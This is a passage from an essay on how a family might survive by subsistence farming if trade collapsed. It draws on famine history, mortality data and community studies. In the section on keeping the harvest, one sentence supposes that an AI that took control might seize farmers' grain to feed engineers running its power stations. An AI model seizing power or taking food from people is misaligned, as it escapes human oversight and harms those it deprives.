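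George Monbiot, a British journalist and environmentalist, thinks Smaje's programme would starve people. In *Tourism, Food, and the Cruel Fantasies of Well Fed People* (Monbiot 2023), he cites research showing that only a quarter of the world's people could live on staple crops grown within 100 km of them. The average minimum distance between people and the crops that could feed them is 2,200 km. World cereal production rose by 280 percent between 1961 and 2014 while the population rose by 136 percent, and nearly all of the extra grain came from higher yields. Long-distance transport also lets a region survive when its own harvest fails. In November 2026, he called attacks on cheap food a formula for mass starvation, because almost three billion people already cannot afford a healthy diet (Monbiot 2026).

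Smaje replies that many poor people are farmers, so low prices keep them poor. He also accuses Monbiot of confusing yield with profit. In *How not to feed the world*, Smaje (2026) says that small farms often match large ones in yield, but their owners can't make a living from selling cheap grain.

If the world's eight billion people lived in families of four like this one, each with 1.9 hectares of wheat and fallow, they would need 3.8 billion hectares, but the world has only about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland. Monbiot is therefore right that premodern yields could not feed everyone, at least on wheat. Smaje can answer that he does not propose premodern yields, and potatoes or a good rotation would take much less land. But even then somebody has to grow food for people who don't farm. Devereaux's family could feed itself and one to four others by working 30 acres with a plough team, but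 could barely feed itself on 5 acres.

Smaje has won a different part of the argument, over protein from factory-grown bacteria, which Monbiot had promoted as a replacement for much of farming. Monbiot used an energy figure that Smaje calculated was about four times too low. According to Smaje (2026), in *Beyond nostalgic modernism*, Monbiot has now corrected the figure but still supports the technology. Smaje estimates that supplying all of humanity's protein this way would take nearly twice the wind and solar electricity that the world generated in 2025. That weakens the case for Monbiot's alternative to farming but does not increase wheat yields.

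Most of this dispute is about what eight billion people should do. A single family can buy eleven acres without affecting the world's food supply, and Monbiot objects to homesteading only as a policy, not as a personal choice. But his point about transport also applies to the family. While lorries and ships are running, it can buy food from elsewhere after a bad harvest. Once they stop, it has only the 625 kg in its store and whatever its neighbours can spare, and the same weather has probably ruined their crops too.

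## How subsistence communities lived and died

For most of history, people fed themselves by foraging or farming without fossil fuels, factory goods or modern medicine. Records of their lives by parish clerks, anthropologists and archaeologists give some idea of how a household might fare if outside supplies stopped.

### Dead children and living grandparents

In most of these societies, about half of all children died before they grew up, compared with about 4 percent today. Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson compiled the evidence in 2013, and Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) explains their results. Across 20 studies of hunter-gatherers, an average of 27 percent of babies died in their first year and 49 percent of children died before puberty. Historical societies, most of which farmed, had almost the same rates.

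Cemeteries are a weak source for child mortality rates. The magazine Archaeology reports Clare McFadden's finding that the number of infants who die in a population depends more on how many are born than on the share who die, so a large number of infant graves may reflect a high birth rate. Written records are more reliable. Sweden has had a national statistical office since 1749, and its data show that between 1750 and 1780, 40 percent of children died before the age of 15.

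Adults did much better than the word "subsistence" suggests. In *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers*, Gurven and Kaplan (2007) compared deaths by age in small societies around the world. Some lived only by foraging, some also grew crops in forest clearings, and others were foragers who had recently settled or gained access to markets and medicine.

| Population | Children who reach 15 | 15-year-olds who reach 45 | Further years expected at 45 |
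|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | 57% | 64% | 21 |
| Foragers who also grow crops | 64% | 61% | 20 |
| Recently settled foragers | 67% | 79% | 25 |
| Sweden, 1751–59 | 60% | 72% | 20 |

Life expectancy at birth is an average that includes people who die in childhood, so it can be low even where many people grow old. If 43 of 100 newborn hunter-gatherers die in childhood at an average age of 2, they live a total of 86 years. If the other 57 live to about 53 on average, they live a total of about 3,021 years. Dividing the combined total by 100 gives a life expectancy of about 31, though few people die near that age. The most common age at death for adults was 72.

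A household living as these communities did would put its children at much greater risk than its adults. Gurven and Kaplan found that young hunter-gatherer children died at over 100 times the 2002 American rate for their age, and 50-year-olds at about five times. A couple who had two babies under hunter-gatherer conditions would have roughly a one in three chance of raising both to 15.

Illness caused 70 percent of the deaths in Gurven and Kaplan's sample. Modern parents know how to prevent some of these deaths. Diarrhoea combined with malnutrition is still one of the main causes of death among small children in subsistence societies, and a parent can treat many cases with clean water mixed with the right amounts of sugar and salt.

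### Two bad harvests in a row

Farmers could usually survive one bad harvest. *Famines in Europe* (Alfani and Ó Gráda) cites an estimate that one harvest in four was poor in preindustrial Europe, but most poor harvests didn't cause a famine. The historian Davenport (2024) reports that historians think a famine usually took at least two failed harvests in a row. *Harvest Shortfalls, Grain Prices, and Famines in Preindustrial England* (Campbell and Ó Gráda, 2011), which uses grain yields going back to 1268, also found consecutive shortfalls behind the worst famines.

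If one harvest in four is poor and each year's weather is independent of the last, a family has about a 39 percent chance of having two poor harvests in a row within ten years. Most such pairs would be milder than the ones that caused famines.

Medieval Europe's worst famine began with the wet autumn of 1314. Flooding and freezing winters ruined three harvests, and 10 to 15 percent of northern Europe's population died. Slavin (2012) estimated in *Market Failure during the Great Famine in England and Wales (1315-7)* that English yields were 40, 60 and 10 percent below normal in the three years. In a later book, quoted in Philobiblon's *Notes from Experiencing Famine in Fourteenth-Century Britain*, he put the falls at 25, 25 and 14 percent.

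Suppose the family of four from the last section, which normally harvests 1,250 kg of wheat, had farmed through those years and saved its usual amount of seed.

| Year | Grain short, using the 2012 figures | Grain short, using the later figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1315 | 500 kg | about 310 kg |
| 1316 | 750 kg | about 310 kg |
| 1317 | 125 kg | 175 kg |
| **Total** | **1,375 kg** | **about 800 kg** |

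A store of 625 kg, enough to cover one half harvest, would have run out during the second year with the larger losses. With the smaller losses, it would have lasted two years and left the family about two months short of grain in the third. A family with 1.4 tonnes in store could have got through in either case, if it kept the grain dry and nobody took it.

Help had to come from regions with different weather. Italy escaped this famine, but moving grain overland was so expensive that most towns relied on farms within a day's journey, according to the textbook *A History of Western Society*. In a later book, Slavin largely blames people for the famine, because food was still available. Estates set aside a disproportionate share of the harvest as seed, some holders hoarded grain, and England imported little from abroad.

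### Trade, relief and remote places

England escaped famine earlier than most of Europe. Its last national famine came in 1597 and killed around 1 percent of the population, with the worst losses in upland and remote areas. Many upland farmers raised animals and bought their grain. When the harvest failed, grain became expensive and most people could no longer afford meat, so these farmers paid more for food while earning less.

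In the 1690s, cold, wet weather helped kill perhaps 10 percent of the people of France and Scotland, but England had no more deaths than usual. Davenport credits better farming, a national grain market and the poor laws, which made each parish tax its residents to feed its poor. Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply, disliked these laws but noticed their effect in 1799. Grain prices had doubled in northern Sweden and tripled in England after bad weather in both countries, yet only the Swedes were grinding birch bark into bread. English parishes had given the poor money for food, which pushed up the price for everybody.

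French wheat markets worked about as well in the famines of 1693–94 and 1709–10 as in ordinary years, according to Ó Gráda's *Markets and Famines in Pre-Industrial Europe* (2005), which checked how quickly prices in one place responded to prices in another. This is evidence against some historians' suspicion that grain markets stop working during a famine, but even a working market brings food only to people who can pay for it.

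After a failed harvest, food from outside helps only if it reaches the people who need it. Finland's harvest of 1867 was about half the normal size, and more than 100,000 of its 1.8 million people died in the famine that followed. Merchants shipped grain to the coast from Russian ports but carried little of it far inland. Mortality was highest in two central provinces and in the remote north.

These cases suggest that remoteness is a disadvantage when the local harvest fails but food is available elsewhere. If a catastrophe stopped transport everywhere, living near a road or port would no longer help people get that food.

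### The Irish potato famine

Potato blight, a disease new to Europe, reached Ireland in 1845 and destroyed about a third of that year's crop. It destroyed nearly all of the next year's crop and most of the crop of 1848. About a million people, or one in eight, died. Ó Gráda, in *Ireland's Great Famine*, attributes Ireland's much worse losses than in other countries where the potato failed to the diet of the poor. Roughly the poorest third of the population ate almost nothing but potatoes, with a man eating 4 to 5 kg a day. Potatoes were already the cheapest food, so people had nothing cheaper to switch to when the crop failed.

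Before the blight, the three million Irish people who depended on potatoes were healthier and lived longer than the poor elsewhere in Europe. A family in the 1830s could reasonably have concluded that potatoes were safe. A household that relied on potatoes today because it had only spades to farm with would face the same danger unless it also had a grain reserve and a second crop.

The government first provided relief by paying hungry people to do public works, which left poorly dressed men labouring outdoors in winter. Soup kitchens then fed three million people a day, and deaths seemed to fall. The government later shifted most relief to workhouses, where about a quarter of the famine's victims died, many of them from infections. Families with more than a quarter of an acre had to give up their land before they could get help, so accepting food could mean losing the farm they would need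 the next year.

Some western counties lost a quarter of their people, while Down and Wexford on the east coast lost very few. Between 1841 and 1851, the number of farmers fell by 14 percent and the number of farm labourers by 24 percent. Those figures include people who emigrated, but they suggest that having land helped. Emigration saved many lives, including among those who stayed, because they had fewer people to share food with, but the landless poor often couldn't afford the fare.

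### St Kilda and Greenland

Small communities could also end without a great famine. St Kilda is a group of islands some 60 km west of the Outer Hebrides in Scotland. Its people kept sheep, grew a little barley and potatoes, and climbed the cliffs for seabirds. Smallpox killed most of them in 1727. Three men and eight boys survived because they were catching gannets on a sea stack. They were stranded there for about nine months because nobody was well enough to fetch them. The landowner then brought in new families from other islands.

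In parts of the nineteenth century, most babies born on St Kilda died, many from tetanus. The deaths stopped in the 1890s after the minister, Angus Fiddes, learned antiseptic midwifery in Glasgow and taught it on the island. But young people kept leaving, and the population halved during the 1920s. In 1930 the last 36 islanders asked the government to evacuate them, partly because too few fit men remained to do the work.

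Writers disagree about why the St Kilda community failed. Some blame tourists, money and a strict church for weakening the old way of life. The archaeologist Andrew Fleming thinks this exaggerates the islanders' isolation, since they had long paid rent in feathers and cloth and traded with visitors. Other small Hebridean islands emptied around the same time because people could live better elsewhere. On that view, leaving was a sensible choice, though it would not have been possible if the mainland had collapsed too.

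The Norse settled Greenland in about 985 and probably numbered 2,000 to 3,000 at their peak. The smaller of their two settlements was empty by the late fourteenth century and the larger by about 1450. In *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond argued that they damaged their soil and clung to European habits as the climate cooled, while the Inuit nearby lived well on seals and fish.

Later evidence has weakened the charge that the Greenland Norse refused to adapt. Chemical traces in their bones show that food from the sea, mostly seal, grew from roughly a fifth of their diet to as much as four-fifths. A study of lake sediments published in 2022 found little sign of cooling in southern Greenland. It did find that the region became drier, which would have left less hay for the cattle. European demand for walrus ivory also fell, so fewer ships came with iron and timber. Some of the Norse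 may simply have gone back to Iceland or Norway. Changing their diet did not save the settlements, though Inuit hunters went on living in Greenland.

### How Tikopia lasted

People have lived on Tikopia, an island of about 5 square kilometres in the Solomon Islands, for roughly 3,000 years. They grow food trees, yams and taro in layers on nearly all the usable land and ferment breadfruit in pits, where it keeps for years. In about 1600 they killed all their pigs, which had been eating food that people needed.

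They also limited their own numbers. Nearly 1,300 people lived there when the anthropologist Raymond Firth arrived in 1928. Firth learned that couples practised withdrawal, that women had abortions and that parents sometimes killed newborns. Younger brothers often stayed unmarried, and some young men set off on sea voyages that they were unlikely to survive. In earlier centuries, people fighting over land had also killed whole groups or driven them out to sea.

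Missionaries and colonial officials discouraged these customs, and the population grew to about 1,750 by 1952. A cyclone then destroyed the crops, and the colonial government had to ship in food. So even the best example of a lasting small community relied on practices that few modern families would accept, and it needed outside help after giving them up.

Tikopia is also famous because its community lasted. Polynesians settled Pitcairn and Henderson too, but Europeans found both islands empty. The people of the two islands had obtained stone and shell by trading with each other and with Mangareva, hundreds of kilometres to the west. Archaeologists think that this trade stopped in about 1500 and that the remaining islanders later died or left.

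### Can a small group keep its skills?

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Tasmanians later stopped making bone tools and eating fish, and by the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than Australians across the strait. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that a population of only a few thousand had been too small to keep its more difficult skills.

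In Henrich's model, everyone copies the most skilled person. Most learners do worse than their teacher, but a few do better by luck or talent, and a bigger group contains more of these. The average skill changes in each generation by

**−a + b × (0.577 + ln N)**

where N is the number of people, a is how far the typical learner falls short of the teacher, and b is how much learners' results vary. The skill survives if this is zero or more. For a fairly easy skill, with a five times as large as b, that takes about 83 people. If a is seven times b, it takes about 616, and at nine times it takes about 4,550.

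Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea in 2010 by counting the kinds of fishing tools used on ten Pacific islands or island groups. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, while Malekula, with 1,100, had 13. Places with more outside contact also tended to have more kinds for their population. But the sample is small, and the pattern has exceptions. The Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had 19 kinds, while Tikopia had 22 with a smaller population.

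Critics dispute the Tasmanian case as well. Dwight Read, also an anthropologist, argued that foragers make more complicated tools where food is harder to get, so the Tasmanians may not have needed complicated ones. Others suggest the Tasmanians gave up fish because seals and seabirds provided more fat for the same effort. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that people don't all copy the single best expert, and that several studies of hunter-gatherers find no link between population size and tools.

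The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a clearer example of loss, because the kayaks they stopped building would undoubtedly still have been useful. An epidemic in the early nineteenth century killed many of their older people, and the survivors no longer knew how to build kayaks or make good bows. They went without both for decades, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s and taught them these skills.

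A family of four is far smaller than any group in these studies. If only one member can deliver a lamb or sharpen a scythe, the family can lose that skill when that person dies. Books reduce this risk because they can outlive their authors, and Henrich's model leaves them out by assuming that people learn only from each other. But it is hard to learn from a book how a scythe should feel in the hand, so a newcomer would do better to live near an experienced farmer.

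### Were people better off after states collapsed?

Subsistence peoples have outlasted many states, and some writers think ordinary people often gained when a state fell. In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James C. Scott argues that early states crowded people and animals together, spread disease, and made farmers grow grain because it was easy to tax. When such a state broke up, its subjects could scatter, eat more varied food and stop paying taxes. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, makes a related argument in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), citing evidence that people grew taller after the Roman Empire fell in the west.

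Skeletal evidence partly supports this. Men in central Italy were about 2 cm shorter under Roman rule than before it or in the Middle Ages. Height reflects food and illness in childhood, so medieval children may have eaten better or been sick less often. But taller people also moved in from the north, and the population had fallen, which left more land for each survivor. People who starve or die on the road are also rarely given a proper burial, so they may be underrepresented among the skeletons.

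Skeletons are also a poor guide to how long people lived. In combined data from several prehistoric cemeteries, only about 4 percent of people seemed to have reached 50. Gurven and Kaplan think this is mostly an error in estimating the age of old bones. When they adjusted the figures to fit the pattern of ageing in living foragers, the share rose to between 24 and 36 percent. An error of that size could easily explain an apparent change in lifespan after a collapse.

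Living foragers are a biased sample too, because anthropologists can't observe groups that have died out. In *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history*, Gurven and Davison (2019) found that all ten small societies they looked at were growing, by an average of 1.6 percent a year. Such growth cannot have lasted long, since a hundred people growing by just 1 percent a year would become 7.5 billion in under 2,000 years. Gurven and Davison conclude that the most realistic explanation for slower long-term growth is a combination of repeated catastrophes and birth or survival rates somewhat lower than today's. Anthropologists have therefore mostly seen these societies in their good years. Gurven and Kaplan mention one group of Nunamiut, an inland people of Alaska, who all died after snow trapped them for the winter without enough food.

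Life outside a state could also be violent, though the level of violence varied widely. Among the Ache of Paraguay, violence, including the killing of infants and clashes with outsiders, caused more than half of all deaths while they lived in the forest. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, it caused about 3 percent. Contact with outsiders brought diseases that killed about 40 percent of the Ache in less than a decade. Among the survivors who settled, death rates in late childhood and adulthood then fell to a quarter to a third of what they had been in the forest, largely because there were fewer killings and forest accidents.

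Scott and Kemp are probably right that some collapses improved life for many survivors, but that is much weaker evidence about a household's chance of surviving. The skills people had when the state fell also matter. A Roman tenant who stopped paying rent already knew how to plough and had probably done farm work since childhood. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be much worse, partly because so few people could now feed themselves.

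A family leaving a city today would have steel tools, vaccinations and a better understanding of infection than anyone in these records before the nineteenth century. But its members would not have grown up farming, and if the catastrophe came in their first few years on the land, they would depend more on the grain they had bought than on their farm.

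## Country and city when food supply broke down

In the twentieth century, food supplies failed in several countries that had railways, factories and large cities. These cases are closer to a modern family's situation than medieval England or Tikopia. They give mixed support to the idea that people who live near the fields will be the last to starve. People in Dutch cities walked to farms for food in 1945, but in the Soviet Union and China, millions of farmers died while the state supplied the cities.

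### The Dutch Hunger Winter

In September 1944 the Allies freed the southern Netherlands but failed to cross the Rhine at Arnhem. The Dutch government in exile called a railway strike to help the Allies. The Germans temporarily banned inland shipping and seized many boats and vehicles. From late December the canals froze for more than a month. The western provinces, with 4.3 million people, could no longer get enough food from the farms of the north-east or coal from the south. Official rations there fell below 750 kilocalories a day by the end of November and to about 500 in January.

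De Zwarte (2020), in the *Introduction* to a history of the famine, estimates that hunger killed about 20,000 of the 2.6 million people affected, or fewer than one in a hundred. Estimates vary with the dates and places historians include. NIOD's *Victims of the Hunger Winter (“Hongerwinter”) (in numbers)* lists several, from 16,000 for the first half of 1945 to "several tens of thousands".

In *Coping at Household and Individual Levels*, de Zwarte (2020) calls the Dutch Hunger Winter essentially a transport problem, because there was food in the country but people could not move enough of it. People in the Betuwe, a farming district between the big rivers, hardly went short of food, according to Europe Remembers' *Hunger trips to Herwijnen*. City people walked dozens of kilometres with handcarts and prams to swap their valuables for food. Few could afford to buy it in the city, where black-market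 bread cost 210 times the official price (The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the Dutch Hunger Winter*).

The German authorities tolerated these trips at first, but from December they barred men aged 17 to 40 from crossing the IJssel, the river between the west and the north-eastern farms. On 1 March 1945 they closed its bridges to all civilians (de Zwarte, 2021, *Prevenir los disturbios y las enfermedades*). Someone who waits until the shops are empty to leave for the country could be stopped in the same way.

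A shipping company that Dutch officials set up in December brought the western Netherlands 1.3 kg of potatoes per person per week, or only about 140 kilocalories a day. Between the end of October and February, trains took roughly 78,000 tonnes of Dutch potatoes to Germany. Those potatoes would have doubled the company's potato deliveries for about 14 weeks.

Food was clearly easier to find in the countryside, but it is unclear whether living there was safer. *Infant and child mortality in the Netherlands 1935–47* (De Zwarte, Ekamper and Lumey, 2023) compared Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague with the rest of the Netherlands.

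| Yearly deaths per 10,000 children | Three cities, before the war | Three cities, in the famine | Rest of the country, before the war | Rest of the country, in the famine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 301 | 922 | 427 | 908 |
| Aged 1–4 | 26 | 109 | 35 | 87 |
| Aged 5–14 | 9 | 27 | 10 | 36 |

During the famine, babies died at almost the same rate in the three cities as in the rest of the country, and older children died more often outside the three cities. The rest of the country included other towns, some of them in the hungry west, so the comparison isn't purely between town and farm, and it also includes the effects of the war. De Zwarte and colleagues cite an estimate of 23,000 more deaths than usual in the six largest western cities, mostly from undernourishment, and 26,500 in the parts of the country that had no famine, mostly from the fighting. Part of the Betuwe was on the front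 line that winter, and German troops flooded it by blowing up a dyke.

Relief also helped children in the cities. Between a third and a half of urban schoolchildren got at least three extra meals a week from school kitchens. Local groups sent more than 40,000 children to foster families in the north-east, where there was more food.

### Russia's potato plots

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, prices in Russia rose about 26-fold in one year, and many employers paid wages months late. People grew more of their own food. According to official figures, household plots supplied about two-thirds of the country's potatoes in 1990 and about 90 percent by the mid-1990s. Their share of vegetables rose from about 30 to over 70 percent, though the plots took up a few percent of the farmland. Poorer families ate less meat and milk, but there was no famine.

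Potatoes and vegetables are only part of a diet, so these figures don't prove that Russians survived by farming, although they are often cited as proof. A city family's plot was commonly 600 square metres. Planted entirely with potatoes and yielding ten tonnes per hectare, it would produce 600 kg, enough to feed four people for about seven weeks. Families still had to buy bread, oil and sugar, which the shops still sold. The sociologist Simon Clarke, who studied household surveys from the 1990s, found that the poorest city families were less likely than others to have a plot, so growing food can't have been the main way the urban poor got by.

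Villagers had bigger plots and often a cow or a pig. Many of them depended on the nearby collective farm, which ploughed their land and supplied feed for their animals, sometimes without its managers' knowledge.

Russia's death rate rose steeply between 1990 and 1994, and men's life expectancy fell by about six years. The main causes were heart disease, alcohol, accidents and violence, which a vegetable plot does little to prevent.

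Many of the people who tended these plots lived in city flats and took the train out to them at weekends. They kept their jobs, doctors and schools, and they already knew how to grow potatoes. Their experience is better evidence for keeping a large allotment than for moving to a farm.

### How the Soviet state starved its farmers

In the late 1920s, the Soviet government wanted to use grain to pay for new factories. From late 1929 it forced peasants to merge their farms into collectives. The harvest of 1931 was poor, but the government did not lower its demands for grain. Where it left peasants too little to eat, they ate their seed and had less to sow for 1932.

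About seven million people died in the Soviet famine of 1932–33, roughly 40 percent of them in Ukraine. In *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024) reconstructed harvests, grain collections and deaths by province in Ukraine, Russia and Belarus. They found that Ukraine grew enough in 1932 to feed everyone there, despite a smaller harvest than in earlier years. They also found that among provinces with the same share of ethnic Ukrainians, those that grew more grain per person did not have fewer deaths.

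If two provinces had the same harvest, the state took more grain from the one with the larger share of Ukrainians, and more people died there. Markevich and colleagues estimate that famine deaths in Ukraine would have been 92 percent lower if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other people. They attribute about half of this difference to the grain collections.

Historians still disagree about what the government intended. Nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukraine. In a leading history of the famine, R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft blame bad weather and heavy demands on productive regions. The provincial figures can't show what Stalin was thinking, but they are hard to explain by weather alone.

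Farmers who still controlled their own harvest seem to have done better. Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine* cites a comparison of Ukrainian districts with similar land, past harvests and weather that found more deaths in the more collectivised ones. Collectives stored their grain together, so officials could take it more easily than from hundreds of separate barns. But in late 1932 activists also searched homes and took potatoes, meat and beans. In January 1933 the government ordered police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine to look for food.

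### Why China's best farmland had more deaths

China's famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, most of them in the countryside. The harvest fell in 1959, and the state took much of it. But Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) calculated in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961* that the countryside as a whole still had almost three times the food needed to prevent mass deaths. Some places must therefore have had far less than others.

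"The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961" found that more people died in regions that grew more food per person, but only in the famine years. The paper attributes this to how the state set grain quotas. Planners set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. Local officials could not easily lower the quota when the harvest failed.

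A made-up example shows how this could hurt the better farmers most. Suppose planners expect one village to grow 400 kg of grain per person and another to grow 250 kg, and set quotas that would leave 220 kg per person in each. Both harvests then fall 20 percent short of expectations.

| Grain per person | Productive village | Poorer village |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 kg | 250 kg |
| Quota | 180 kg | 30 kg |
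| Actual harvest | 320 kg | 200 kg |
| Left after the quota | 140 kg | 170 kg |

The productive village grows much more than the other but keeps less. If the state had taken the same percentages of the actual harvest, 45 percent from the productive village and 12 percent from the other, each would have kept 176 kg per person.

Meng and colleagues estimate that this system accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the famine's deaths. Chinese officials had exaggerated their harvests, so the economists estimated production from weather and land. They also checked the pattern against the number of people in each county born around the famine and still alive in 1990. Other researchers attribute part of the death toll to local leaders whose political zeal led them to take extra grain.

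Chinese peasants could not prepare for the shortage by storing grain, because the state banned private stores and sent people to search for hidden ones. Villagers ate in communal kitchens, and when the kitchens ran out of food, the government stopped them from moving elsewhere. Some illegally ate unripe crops from the fields. Their lifelong farming experience and many neighbours helped them little when they could not keep what they grew.

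### Cuba after 1990

Cuba had imported about half its food and depended on the Soviet bloc for fuel. When the bloc collapsed, Cuba's foreign trade fell by 80 percent and the food energy available per person fell by 40 percent, according to *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances*. *Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans* cites surveys in the cities of Havana and Cienfuegos in which average intake fell from 2,899 kilocalories a day in 1988 to 1,863 in 1993.

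Adults lost about 5 kg on average, and they walked and cycled more because petrol was scarce. *Status of Novel Cardiovascular Risk Factor and Cardiovascular Disease Risk* notes a fall in obesity. Deaths from diabetes and heart disease dropped quickly between 1997 and 2002. Weight loss may have caused some of that drop, though the number of people living with these diseases kept rising.

The shortage also did serious harm. More people caught tuberculosis, and more died of infections. An epidemic of nerve damage affected about 50,000 people between 1991 and 1993, many of whom lost part of their sight. The main cause seems to have been a lack of B vitamins, made worse by smoking. The epidemic faded after the government gave vitamin tablets to the whole population. A family that stores only rice and sugar could develop a similar deficiency, and a few bottles of vitamins would be a cheap precaution.

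Cuba had no mass starvation, probably in large part because of rationing. Every household had a ration book for cheap basic food, so the shortage was spread fairly widely. If a fifth of Cubans had kept eating 2,899 kilocalories a day in 1993, the rest would have averaged only about 1,600. Infant mortality kept falling during the crisis, which suggests that mothers and babies got some protection.

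People in Havana grew vegetables in raised beds on vacant lots, often without manufactured fertiliser or pesticides. These urban gardens are better known than Cuba's food rationing, but much of their expansion came after the worst year, and they supplied mostly vegetables and herbs, which contain few calories. Farmers trained large numbers of oxen to replace tractors, and from October 1994 the government let them sell surplus crops at open markets. Cuba also kept importing food and fuel, in smaller amounts.

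The surveys of food intake covered only two cities, so they don't show whether Cuban farmers ate better. Farmers did have food to trade, and some people from Havana went to the country to barter for it.

### Could a city feed itself?

In *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, Boyd and Wilson (2025) asked how far a city could feed itself from land in and around it if trade stopped. They chose Palmerston North in New Zealand, whose population of 91,800 is close to the world median for a city. They used aerial photographs to measure lawns, parks, school grounds and golf courses, then worked out which crops would feed the most people.

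If residents planted three-quarters of this land with peas, they could feed about 20 percent of the city. One person needs 292 square metres of peas, but the average house had 150 square metres of usable garden, so even a fully planted garden would supply only about half of one person's food. The rest of the city could live on 1,140 hectares of potatoes grown just outside it, and another 110 hectares of oilseed rape would supply enough fuel for the farm machines. Together these fields would cover an area a little over a third the size of the city.

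Boyd and Wilson's result is encouraging for people in small cities surrounded by good farmland, but it depends on modern farming. Their figures imply a yield of about 60 tonnes of potatoes per hectare, roughly six times what a household might expect without industrial inputs. At 15 tonnes per hectare, about what Irish farmers got before the blight, the city would need around 4,800 hectares of potatoes. Boyd and Wilson also assume that electricity and piped water keep working. They point out that the city would need enough seed for the first planting and a fuel refinery built beforehand. People would also need food until the first harvest.

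In a severe nuclear winter, the city might feed only 3 percent of its people from its own land, and it would need more than 6,000 hectares outside the city to grow food. A large city of tower blocks would have far less garden space per person and might have to bring food from much further away. Someone worried about a loss of trade could therefore get much of the benefit of moving to a farm by moving from London or New York to a small farming city, provided the city had a plan.

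### Keeping the harvest

Dutch farmers and Russian villagers kept enough of their food to eat and trade, but Ukrainian and Chinese peasants often could not. A household's safety in the country therefore depends partly on who might take its crops.

Our family of four normally harvests 1,250 kg of wheat and saves 250 kg for seed. Suppose an emergency government demands a fixed 375 kg. In a normal year, the family has 625 kg left to eat, which lasts seven and a half months. If the harvest is half the usual size, the family has 250 kg left after the quota, all of which it needs for seed. It then has nothing to eat unless it gives up next year's crop.

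Governments don't always take food so ruthlessly. In the Second World War, British officials told farmers what to plant, bought most of the harvest and could evict farmers who managed their land badly, but farm families did not starve. The economist Amartya Sen argued that famines do not happen in functioning democracies, because voters and newspapers would punish a government that allowed one. This protection might disappear in a collapse. If an AI took control and needed engineers to run its power stations, it would have much the same reason to take grain from farmers as Soviet planners had when they took it to feed factory workers.

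Being remote helps if the officials are weak or have little fuel, since a few sacks of wheat may not be worth a day's drive. It helps less if they have plenty of staff and a list of farms. Growing root crops may help too, because they are harder to find and carry than grain.

Hungry people may steal food even when the government does not take it. In the Netherlands, German authorities punished looting and black-market trading harshly during the famine, sometimes with execution. In Russia, thieves dug up potatoes from unguarded plots, and some owners harvested early or took turns keeping watch. Two adults on a lone farm who split a nine-hour night watch each lose four and a half hours of sleep every night just before the harvest, when they most need their strength. Each adult would do one of these watches every fifth night if five neighbouring couples shared them.

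Dutch churches used their links with farming communities to find food for the cities and homes for hungry children. A newcomer who has spent several years helping at other people's harvests is more likely to get this kind of help from neighbours than one who arrived last month. Someone who knows nobody may have to pay black-market prices.

None of these people lost all industrial supplies. Russian gardeners had trains, Cubans had some imported fuel, and the Soviet and Chinese states could still move grain by rail. The Dutch famine lasted about six months. Red Cross ships brought food from February 1945, Allied bombers began dropping more on 29 April, and the German surrender in May opened the roads.

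## Choosing a group: the Amish, communes and lone households

A household that moves to the country also has to choose whether to join an established community such as the Amish, help start a commune, or live alone, perhaps with paid guards.

### How many people are enough?

Suppose each adult has a 5 percent chance of being too ill or injured to work in harvest week. A household with two adults has about a 10 percent chance of losing at least half its workers. If 20 adults bring in their harvests together, they will often be one person short, but the chance of losing ten is negligible. This assumes that people fall ill independently, which would not be true in an epidemic like the one at Okak.

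Foragers insure each other in much the same way. *Sedentarization and maternal childcare networks* describes how households share food and childcare when sickness or an accident leaves one unable to provide for itself. According to *Social Structure Facilitated the Evolution of Care-giving*, hunters give meat to sick people and later receive food when they are ill themselves, though not always from the people they helped. This sharing works only if people expect to stay together for years.

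A bigger group also has room for a midwife, a smith and several people who can plough, so it is less likely to lose a skill when someone dies, the way the Polar Inuit lost kayak-building. It can share night watches, and its children have a better chance of finding someone to marry. If 50 people are spread evenly between birth and age 70, a 20-year-old has about four people of the opposite sex within five years of their own age, and some may be siblings or cousins. In a group of 150 there are about eleven.

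But people in large groups quarrel more. *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life* uses homicide among hunter-gatherers to measure the stress of living together. It estimates that once about 50 people live together without formal ways of settling disputes, killings account for half of all adult deaths. Violence varied so much between foraging peoples that the estimate is a poor forecast for any one group. If a few families who had left office jobs fell out, they would be much more likely to separate than to kill each other.

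Utopian communities tend to have about 50, 150 or 500 members, according to research cited in *The fractal structure of communities of practice*. One explanation is that people can keep track of only about 150 relationships, but *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed* disputes the comparisons with other primates behind that figure. The Hutterites, who hold their property in common and farm on the North American plains, usually divide a colony when it reaches roughly 150 people. They make decisions through nested levels of authority among baptised married men, according to *Modeling Group Size and Scalar Stress by Logistic Regression*. Hutterites drive large modern tractors, so a close farming community does not require low technology.

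### How the Amish choose their technology

The Amish are the best-known example of a community that limits its technology. Each congregation, or district, has its own *Ordnung*, a mostly unwritten set of rules about dress, work and machines. When members want to use something new, the bishop and ministers discuss it and often consult other districts. Sometimes they let a few people try it first, as the technology writer Kevin Kelly has described. Baptised men and women affirm the rules twice a year, before communion. The church can expel and shun a member who keeps breaking them.

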